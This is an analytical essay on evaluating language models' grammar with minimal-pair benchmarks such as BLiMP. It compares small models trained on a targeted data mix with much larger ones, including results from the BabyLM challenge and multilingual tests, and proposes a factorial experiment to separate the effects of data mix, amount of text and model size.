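The majority agreed with BLiMP's labels on 96.4% of the 335 pairs that people judged. In the other 12 or so, people either mostly preferred the "unacceptable" sentence or were evenly split. If the unchecked pairs are similar, around 2,400 of BLiMP's 67,000 pairs have labels that most speakers would not support. Warstadt and colleagues kept a paradigm if the majority agreed with at least four of its five labels, and they dropped the two that fell short. Five pairs are enough to catch a badly designed paradigm, but too few to catch one in which a tenth of the pairs are faulty.

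BLiMP follows mainstream American English, so "Suzy don't lie" would count as wrong, although some speakers accept it. The reflexive pairs rely on stereotyped genders for names. "Mark imagines Erin might admire herself" is labeled correct on the assumption that Erin is a woman, and people chose it only 75% of the time. Verbs can also have a second use that the template doesn't account for. "Boast" normally takes no object, but "The spa boasts 10 pools" is fine.

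BLiMP's templates also produce implausible sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that the two sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference between them comes from the grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* disputes this, citing evidence that implausibility can affect people's judgements even when they choose between two sentences.

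Hu and colleagues' theory partly supports Warstadt and colleagues, because an improbable message lowers the probability of both sentences equally. But the effects don't cancel when the unacceptable sentence is one error away from a much more common message. This is more likely when the intended message is strange. Implausible sentences therefore distort the comparison most in pairs like the one about Margaret, where the two sentences are not close versions of each other.

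### What counting word sequences achieves

The 5-gram model in the table scored 61.2% on BLiMP overall, above guessing but well below OpenAI's GPT-2 (81.5%). Its results on individual paradigms show how strong some of them are as evidence of grammatical knowledge. It chose "Craig explored that grocery store" over the version with "stores" 88% of the time, but scored 50%, no better than guessing, on pairs like "Tracy praises those lucky guys", where an adjective separates the two words that must agree. When another noun came between subject and verb, it scored 24% or less because it matched the verb to the nearer noun.

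A model could score well on the last kind of pair without knowing how subjects work. The subject in those pairs is always the first noun, so the model could just make the verb agree with whichever noun comes first. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* makes this point about several paradigms and estimates that about half of BLiMP is uninformative in this way. The paper also compares BabyBERTa with two 5-gram models trained on the same speech to children, one counting words and the other parts of speech. At least one of them beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 paradigms and on about a third of BLiMP's.

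A model's success on a test is evidence that it learned the grammar only if it could not have passed some other way. This limits the argument, made by some researchers, that success tells us more than failure because one success proves that learning is possible while a failure can have many causes. Reporting a 5-gram model's score beside each result would show where counting short word sequences is enough to pass. On questions like "David would cure what snake?", for example, a 5-gram model trained on a larger corpus of news scored 96%, while a small GPT-2 reached only 63% even after targeted injection. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual set of minimal pairs for words like "ever", includes such a baseline, and its 5-gram models averaged 63.2%.

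The same critics prefer sentences from the linguistics literature, which are more varied and which many speakers have rated. On one such collection, they found that language models' judgments were inconsistent with people's. Hu and colleagues reply that loosely matched pairs can make a model look worse than it is. One pair they examined compares "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence" with an acceptable sentence about apples falling to a lower deck. Because the two sentences have unrelated meanings, a difference in their probabilities is weak evidence about grammar. Hu and colleagues dropped the quarter of the pairs whose sentences differed most before comparing models with human ratings themselves.

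### Asking the model for a judgement

Researchers could also ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, as linguists ask people. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada did this with three language models and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards "yes". Hu and colleagues object that the question tests more than grammar. The model also has to know what "grammatical" means and answer questions truthfully, so a model that never saw the word in training could know the rules of English and still fail. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared asking models with measuring the probabilities they assign to sentences. Hu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that asking systematically underestimates what models know.

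This objection is probably weaker for current chatbots, whose developers train them to answer questions, but asking them has another drawback. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that web-scale training text may well include linguistics textbooks and articles that discuss the key examples. A chatbot could reject "Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory?" because it has read about islands, as a linguistics student might. Its answer would then show knowledge about grammar rather than the knowledge that guides its own sentences.

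Probability scores are harder to interpret for chatbots too. The theory assumes that a model has learned fairly accurately how often people write things. Fine-tuning a model to give helpful answers changes its probabilities, so a pair that is informative for a base model may be less so for the chatbot built from it. A researcher who compares the two by probability alone could therefore mistake a change in style for a change in grammatical knowledge.

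The two methods may differ most on disputed usage. When asked about a contested norm, a model can repeat what a style guide recommends while its probabilities follow what most people write. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on Ukrainian minimal pairs, focusing on norms that are contested in practice. It includes subject–verb agreement, which current models already handle well, only as a control. The table's scores for BLiMP's nine hard paradigms all come from probabilities, so they don't show whether a 2026 chatbot would pick the right sentence if shown both.

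### Newer and hidden tests

Test designers have started to fix some of these faults. For *BLiMP-RO* (2026), 50 to 56 native Romanian speakers judged every item, whereas people checked only 0.5% of BLiMP's pairs. *BLiMPPI* (2026) used auditors to mark pairs that lacked the intended contrast. *TatBLiMP* (2026), for Tatar, a Turkic language, avoids templates. About a quarter of its grammatical sentences come from Tatar prose and poetry, and the rest were adapted from a Turkish test or written by hand. Each ungrammatical sentence differs by one morpheme, the smallest meaningful part of a word, and the change imitates a realistic mistake. A native speaker approved every pair. These pairs come much closer to the theory's conditions than most of the nine hard paradigms do.

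Testing on new sentences also guards against models that have seen the test or been tuned to it. BLiMP has been public since 2019, so later web corpora may contain it. Warstadt and colleagues, who organised the first BabyLM challenge, kept some of their tests hidden until three weeks before the submission deadline, which left teams little time to adapt. But the hidden tests covered meaning and discourse, so they provide little evidence about whether teams had tuned their models to BLiMP's grammar pairs. New test sentences matter most for targeted injection, because its synthetic sentences follow the same templates as the test.

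Hand-written sets tend to be small, so chance affects their scores more. *BLiMP-RO* has about ten pairs per construction, and a model that guessed would score 70% or more on a construction about one time in six. BLiMP has 1,000 pairs per paradigm, which makes such a score by guessing very unlikely, but any flaw in a template is repeated in all 1,000 pairs.

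## When a small model beats a much larger one

Much of the case for composition rests on head-to-head results. Renduchintala and Bhatia's GPT-2 models, with 124 million parameters, outscored Llama 3 70B on several BLiMP paradigms. Entrants in the BabyLM challenge outscored Llama 2 70B on BLiMP as a whole. In some languages, small models of that language alone handle agreement better than large multilingual models do. The argument from such a result to the importance of the mix goes like this:

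1. A small model whose training text has mix M scores higher than a much larger model on test T.
2. Nothing but the mix favours the small model.
3. T measures grammar.
4. The result holds beyond T.

So composition matters more than scale.

Most of the trouble is in the second premise, because models from different laboratories differ in far more than their text. A simple sum shows why that matters:

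small model's score − large model's score = mix − scale + everything else

"Mix" is the number of points the small model gains from its better-chosen text. "Scale" is the number the large model gains from more text and more parameters. "Everything else" covers any other advantage of the small model, such as a scoring method that favors it. The small model's lead is roughly mix plus everything else, minus scale, though the effects may not add up exactly. If the small model wins by one point and everything else contributes ten, then scale outweighed the mix by nine.

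### Injected GPT-2 against Llama 3 70B

Renduchintala and Bhatia published Llama 3 70B's scores on four of the nine paradigms they targeted. The table compares these scores, in percent, with those of the four GPT-2 models whose injected text targeted the same paradigms.

| Test | Llama 3 70B | GPT-2 with "only" text | GPT-2 with "there" text | GPT-2 with reconstruction text | GPT-2 with subject-island text |
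|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" and "ever" | 63.8 | 69.4 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 28.8 |
| "There" and quantifiers | 57.6 | 19.5 | 51.8 | 21.8 | 11.3 |
| Reconstruction | 49.6 | 39.5 | 42.8 | 78.9 | 42.7 |
| Subject island | 49.9 | 41.3 | 36.1 | 39.0 | 52.2 |
| Average of these four | 55.2 | 42.4 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 33.8 |
| All of BLiMP | 84.2 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 75.4 |

Small GPT-2 models beat Llama on three of the four paradigms, but a different model won each time, and only on the paradigm its training text targeted. No single GPT-2 came within ten points of Llama's average across the four, and Llama led by at least seven points on the whole test.

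The wins also differ in strength. The 29-point lead on reconstruction is far too large to be chance. The 5.6-point lead on "only" and "ever" is modest, since scores on that paradigm varied by 28 points among GPT-2 models trained without targeted text. The 2.3-point lead on the subject island is within the margin of error for a test with 1,000 pairs. The smaller Llama 3 8B scored 62.3% on "there" and 56.4% on the subject island, so the injected models win two contests against it and lose two.

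Choosing the nine paradigms on which the baseline scored below 50% is a sensible way to find failures to repair but a poor way to compare models, because one model's worst results are unlikely to represent the rest of its grammar.

A single small model would need synthetic text for all nine constructions, and if they shared the one percent equally, each would get about 0.11%. In the runs with a dose of 0.1%, only the reconstruction score still beat Llama's, at 71.3%. The other three scores were well below Llama's, at 31.0% on "only" and "ever", 25.2% on "there" and 43.9% on the subject island. A developer could instead give each construction its own one percent, but Renduchintala and Bhatia did not train a model that way, and text for one construction often changed the scores on others.

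A fairer comparison than the one with Llama uses the same GPT-2 network trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. Both runs have the same design and number of parameters, so they differ mainly in the mix and amount of text.

| Test | 100 million tokens, 1% targeted | 10 billion tokens, web only |
|---|---|---|
| "Only" and "ever" | 69.4 | 57.8 |
| "There" and quantifiers | 51.8 | 23.2 |
| Reconstruction | 78.9 | 36.2 |
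| Subject island | 52.2 | 44.5 |
| All of BLiMP | 75.4 to 76.7 | 80.1 |

Here the model trained on targeted text scores higher in all four comparisons, but the model trained on a hundred times more web text scores higher overall. A small change in the mix improved performance on a chosen construction more than a very large increase in the amount did, while the increase in amount helped more with English grammar as BLiMP samples it. This result is less striking than a small model beating one with 70 billion parameters, but it is much better evidence.

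### Scale inside the synthetic text

GPT-OSS 120B, which wrote the injected passages, has nearly a thousand times as many parameters as the GPT-2 models that learned from them. If the gains depend on its ability to write fluent legal notices and sports reports around a rare construction, the small models still need a large model to write some of their training data.

How much this matters depends on what the generator contributed. The prompts already contained a template for each construction, so the grammatical pattern came from people. A short script could fill the same templates with words, as the script behind BLiMP did, and produce 3,000 sentences without a language model. If those sentences raised the scores as much, the generator's size would be irrelevant. If they didn't, the fluent surrounding prose probably matters. Renduchintala and Bhatia did not make this comparison or report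 how GPT-OSS 120B itself scores on the nine paradigms. If that model can write "It's herself who Karen criticized" on request but gives the ungrammatical version a higher probability, that would be a reason to question what the test measures.

Using natural examples also requires a large amount of text, because the examples have to be found in it. If one suitable sentence appeared in every billion tokens, collecting 3,000 would mean searching 3 trillion tokens of web text. Collecting 30, the number that was enough for reconstruction, would still mean searching 30 billion.

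Renduchintala and Bhatia have a good reply to much of this. They call their result an existence proof, which does not require a matched comparison. If a 124-million-parameter network scores 78.9% on reconstruction, then neither 70 billion parameters nor trillions of tokens are necessary for that score. But this does not show that the amount of data matters less than its composition. They acknowledge that they did not test injection in models with billions of parameters. If the same passages also raised Llama's score, composition would matter at both sizes, and the small model's lead would show only that Llama had not been trained on them.

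### The BabyLM winners against Llama 2

In the 2023 BabyLM challenge, several models trained on about 100 million words scored as well on BLiMP as Llama 2 70B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The organisers, Warstadt and colleagues, wrote that the winning design had outperformed models trained on trillions of words. ELC-BERT, the winner of the two text-only tracks, is a masked model. The table compares its results with those of two models trained on large corpora and the organisers' best baseline.

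| Model | Kind | Training text | BLiMP | Language understanding (GLUE) | Preference for grammatical rules (MSGS) | Dialogue and questions (BLiMP supplement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | causal | 2 trillion tokens | 84 | 84 | 0.26 | 75 |
| RoBERTa-base | masked | about 30 billion words | 87 | 79 | 0.24 | 76 |
| ELC-BERT, over 450 passes | masked | 98 million words | 85 | 78 | 0.47 | 77 |
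| ELC-BERT, 20 passes | masked | 98 million words | 83 | 75 | 0.25 | 67 |
| OPT-125M, 20 passes | causal | 98 million words | 75 | 70 | 0.13 | 68 |

GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE are collections of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. MSGS tests whether a model learns a grammatical generalisation or a superficial one from ambiguous examples, with scores from −1 to 1. The supplement consists of minimal pairs about topics such as turn-taking in conversation.

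ELC-BERT scored ten points higher on BLiMP than the OPT-125M baseline, but both learned from the same corpus, so the mix can't explain any of that gap. When models of the same type are compared, the one trained on more text was ahead. Among causal models, Llama 2 beat OPT-125M by nine points, and among masked models, RoBERTa beat ELC-BERT by two. The small model won only when ELC-BERT, a masked model, was compared with Llama 2, a causal one. Masked models lead causal ones by about nine points in the pooled BLiMP scores, so that comparison was uneven. RoBERTa also beat Llama 2, by three points, with a tiny fraction of its parameters and text, but that doesn't show that RoBERTa had the better mix. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, the best of the models with complete BLiMP results was also a RoBERTa.

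Repeated training also explains part of the result. ELC-BERT's developers trained it with more than 450 passes over the 98-million-word corpus, about 44 billion words in total, and more than 2,000 passes over the 10-million-word corpus. Wilcox and colleagues retrained it with 20 passes, like the baselines, though they could not reproduce the original set-up exactly. Its BLiMP score fell by two points, its supplement score by ten points and its MSGS score by almost half. At 20 passes ELC-BERT no longer stood out, and McGill-BERT, another entry, scored a point higher on BLiMP.

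ELC-BERT's overall win over Llama 2 depends on its MSGS score. Its combined score was 0.74, against 0.71 for Llama 2. MSGS counts for a fifth of the combined score, so ELC-BERT's 0.21 lead there adds about 0.04, more than the 0.03 margin. With 20 passes, its MSGS score falls and that lead disappears.

The small model's 450 passes over the same corpus add to the computation used in training but not to the number of distinct words it sees. The repetition therefore counts against it in a comparison of computation, but not in an estimate of how many distinct words a model needs to learn grammar.

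### Filtered items, scoring and the best of many entries

The organisers also removed every test item containing a word that occurred fewer than twice in the 10-million-word corpus. Llama 2 and RoBERTa were tested on the same filtered set. Rare words lower small models' scores most, so the filter probably removed many of the items on which extra text helps. It does not seem to have changed Llama's result much, since Llama 3 70B scored about the same on the full test as Llama 2 did on the filtered one. The filter's effect on the small models is harder to judge because the organisers published no unfiltered scores for them.

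Picking the top scorer from many models biases the comparison in its favour. Teams entered 162 models, 24 of them in the main 100-million-word track. If those 24 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still score about two standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation were one point, that would be two points, as large as any winner's lead over Llama 2. Llama 2 did not get this advantage, because the organisers did not pick it from a set of competing versions. Chance does not fully explain the results, though, because models with ELC-BERT's underlying design, called LTG-BERT, took the top two places in the main track and first place in the 10-million-word track.

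Even that design's score can vary widely. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* reports that the organisers trained LTG-BERT as a baseline for the 2024 challenge. The training loss jumped suddenly with the original code, so they switched to another implementation, which was still somewhat unstable. Their model scored 69.2% on BLiMP, compared with 86% for the previous year's LTG-BERT. The corpus and the method of scoring masked models had also changed. The 17-point difference between the two versions, trained under the same word limit, is larger than any gap between the winners and Llama 2.

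The third BabyLM challenge shows how much the scoring method can affect results. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) trained six versions of GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which learns to predict both next words and hidden ones. They scored each version on next-word prediction and again on hidden-word prediction (masked scoring), using the same network and training text. All six did better with masked scoring, by 0.6 to 5.2 points on an average of language tests that includes BLiMP.

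The organisers also limited training that year to ten passes over a 100-million-word corpus. Some entries still matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama on BLiMP, so hundreds of passes are not essential for that. But no entry in the main text-only track beat the GPT-BERT baselines. The best GPT-BERT averaged 63.0% on the language tests. A plain GPT-2 trained on the same corpus for the same number of passes averaged 55.4%, so the difference again came from the method.

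The challenge does show that grammar, as BLiMP measures it, gains little from extra text. RoBERTa had about 300 times as much text as ELC-BERT and scored two points higher. This gives some support to the view that mix matters more than amount, but it doesn't show that mix has a large effect. In 2023 the organisers attributed the most consistent gains to network design, training objectives, preprocessing and careful tuning, which are neither mix nor scale in the usual sense.

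### One language against many

Comparisons between languages remove one of these difficulties. *Goldfish* (2024) presents small causal models for 350 languages, each trained on at most about a gigabyte of text in one language. The larger ones have 125 million parameters. In many languages with little digital text, Goldfish models predict text better than large multilingual models, which often do worse than a table of word-pair frequencies. The large models are also causal, so the same scoring formula applies to both.

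*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) tests agreement in 101 languages with minimal pairs. It lists 25 languages in which one model did significantly better than the others, though two of these narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. The small Goldfish models were best in 14, including Faroese (99.6%), Welsh (99.4%), Icelandic (98.4%), Wolof (97.0%) and Northern Sami (96.9%). Llama 3 70B was best in seven, six of which nobody now learns as a mother tongue, such as Latin (92.1%), Sanskrit (81.4%) and Gothic (75.4%). Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, was best in three, and Cohere's Aya, with 32 billion, was best in French. So a small model can beat one several hundred times its size, but the larger models do better in languages that have left only a little text. A plausible reason is that a multilingual model can borrow from related languages when there is too little text to learn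 from directly.

Agreement tests also leave little room for scale to help. In English, models nearly master the easier kinds of agreement after training on 10 million words. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes the agreement test MultiBLiMP as fairly simple because Goldfish models average 95.8% on it across European languages. *BLiMPPI*, which tests polarity items (words like "ever"), is harder. The table shows percentage scores for five languages that both tests cover, with polarity items first and agreement second in each cell.

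| Model | Icelandic (47 polarity pairs) | Armenian (42) | Greek (87) | Slovak (294) | Urdu (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish 125M | 91.5 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 98.4 | 93.1 / 98.8 | 96.3 / 95.2 | 95.0 / 96.4 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 6.4 / 67.8 | 14.3 / 72.7 | 95.4 / 99.3 | 89.8 / 96.3 | 53.3 / 87.6 |
| Gemma 27B | 93.6 / 96.0 | 97.6 / 97.9 | 96.6 / 99.5 | 95.6 / 95.7 | 96.7 / 97.5 |
| OLMo 32B | 55.3 / 79.7 | 45.2 / 86.9 | 69.0 / 96.9 | 50.3 / 77.2 | 83.3 / 96.5 |
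| Llama 70B | 85.1 / 91.0 | 92.9 / 98.4 | 92.0 / 99.3 | 84.4 / 91.8 | 98.3 / 97.5 |

Goldfish beats Llama 70B on polarity items in four of the five languages, but Gemma 27B beats Goldfish in four of the five. Most of these gaps amount to only a few pairs. In Icelandic, Gemma got 44 of the 47 pairs right, Goldfish 43 and Llama 40. Only Slovak has enough pairs for Goldfish's 12-point lead over Llama to mean much.

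Among the large models, the choice of training languages clearly mattered more than size. EuroLLM's developers concentrated on the official languages of the European Union and a few others, which include Greek and Slovak but not Icelandic, Armenian or Urdu. It scored 90% to 95% on polarity items in Greek and Slovak, and between 6% and 53% in the other three languages. OLMo, whose developers concentrated on English, did poorly in nearly every language despite having 32 billion parameters.

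But this result is hard to use as evidence about composition, because the share of Icelandic in a corpus is hard to separate from the amount. Goldfish's gigabyte of Icelandic is very roughly 250 million tokens. Llama 3's training text was about 8% non-English, or some 1.2 trillion tokens if the total was 15 trillion. Llama was therefore trained on more Icelandic than Goldfish only if Icelandic made up more than about one in 5,000 of those non-English tokens. If it made up less, Goldfish had more data in the only language the test covers, and its win is evidence that amount matters. If it made up more, the likelier explanation is that the other languages competed with Icelandic in Llama's training, which would be evidence that the mix matters. The published scores aren't enough to determine which is the case.

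Small and large models can also differ in their tokenizers. Charpentier and colleagues describe a Slovak replication of the BabyLM challenge in which a tokenizer made for English broke sentences into more pieces, so the same number of tokens covered less text. A tokenizer built for the language the model is learning avoids this problem. In the replication, choosing a better tokenizer helped more than changing the network or the order of the text.

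### Abilities that did not follow

Renduchintala and Bhatia limit their suggestion to formal linguistic competence, and they tested only on BLiMP. The BabyLM challenge included other tests, and the small models' success on grammar mostly did not carry over to them.

On GLUE, Llama 2 led the 2023 winners by six to eleven points, although the conditions favoured the winners. The organisers fine-tuned the small models on labelled examples of each task, while Llama saw only a few examples in its prompt. The organisers' small baselines had often done no better than guessing when tested that way. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the internal mechanism for learning from a prompt develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far beyond the challenge's limits. By 2025, the entries that matched Llama on BLiMP still scored below it on GLUE.

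The small models did worse on world knowledge than on grammar. In 2024 the organisers added EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the physical and social world by comparing the probabilities a model gives to plausible and implausible texts. Most entries scored close to 50%, which is chance. The highest score that year was 58.4%, from GPT-BERT, which scored 86.1% on BLiMP. Some teams had first reported 60% to 70%, but the evaluation software had counted ties as correct, and most of the advantage disappeared when the organisers broke ties at random. They suggest that the corpus may not contain the knowledge the test requires. If so, a different mix might help, but nobody has shown that a corpus of 100 million words could contain enough of it.

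The small models also lag in pragmatics, the use of context to work out what a speaker means. Askari and colleagues tested them on the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation expect one another to be truthful, relevant and suitably informative. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but both did much worse than children. The models had the most difficulty judging whether an utterance was informative enough.

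Wilcox and colleagues argue that people still have reason to train a 70-billion-parameter model because small models don't do as well. The small models write repetitive and sometimes nonsensical text, and they follow instructions badly. Short tests that compare two sentences don't reveal these weaknesses.

Outside grammar, several studies that Wilcox and colleagues review found that smaller models predicted how long people take to read each word better than many recent large models did. This may be because large models are better than people at anticipating rare words. Model size and the amount of training data explain the smaller models' advantage at least as well as the mix of data does.

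This limits what we can conclude about a small model in general from its BLiMP score, but it doesn't refute a claim about grammar alone.

### An experiment that would separate the factors

The comparisons above all change several things together. A factorial experiment would change the mix, the amount of text and the size of the network independently, and train a model for every combination. One workable version has three levels of each:

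| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Mix | web text only; web text with 9% random synthetic text; web text with 9% targeted text, 1% for each of the nine constructions |
| Distinct tokens | 100 million; 1 billion; 10 billion |
| Parameters | 124 million; 1.2 billion; 12 billion |

With three random seeds for each combination, this comes to 81 models. If each processes at most 10 billion tokens, the experiment takes about 0.3% of the computation needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model once on 15 trillion tokens. The 12-billion-parameter models account for 90% of that, so a university group could drop them and still learn most of what it wanted to know about the smaller sizes.

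A 12-billion-parameter network would soon memorise 100 million tokens with repeated passes over the text, so the researchers should stop each run when predictions on unseen text stop improving, and save copies of the model during training. They could then compare models after equal numbers of passes and after equal numbers of processed tokens. All the models should be causal and use the same tokenizer, so that the same scoring formula works for all of them.

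Someone who has not seen the injection templates should write new test sentences for the same rules, including pairs in which both sentences fit the template but only one is grammatical. The researchers should choose the failing constructions from one baseline run and measure gains against other baseline runs, because a paradigm chosen for its low score will usually score somewhat higher on the next run by chance. They should also report unfiltered results for every paradigm, and include GLUE and EWoK to see whether anything else changes.

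The gain from the mix would then be the score with targeted text minus the score with random synthetic text, for the same model size and amount of text. If that gain shrank as the corpus or the network grew, the mix and scale would be substitutes, as the competition between frequent and rare features predicts. If it stayed large in the biggest models with the most text, scale would not fix the difficulty with those constructions, at least up to 10 billion tokens. If it disappeared on the new test sentences, the small models would have learned templates, and their wins over Llama would be weak evidence about grammar in models of any size.
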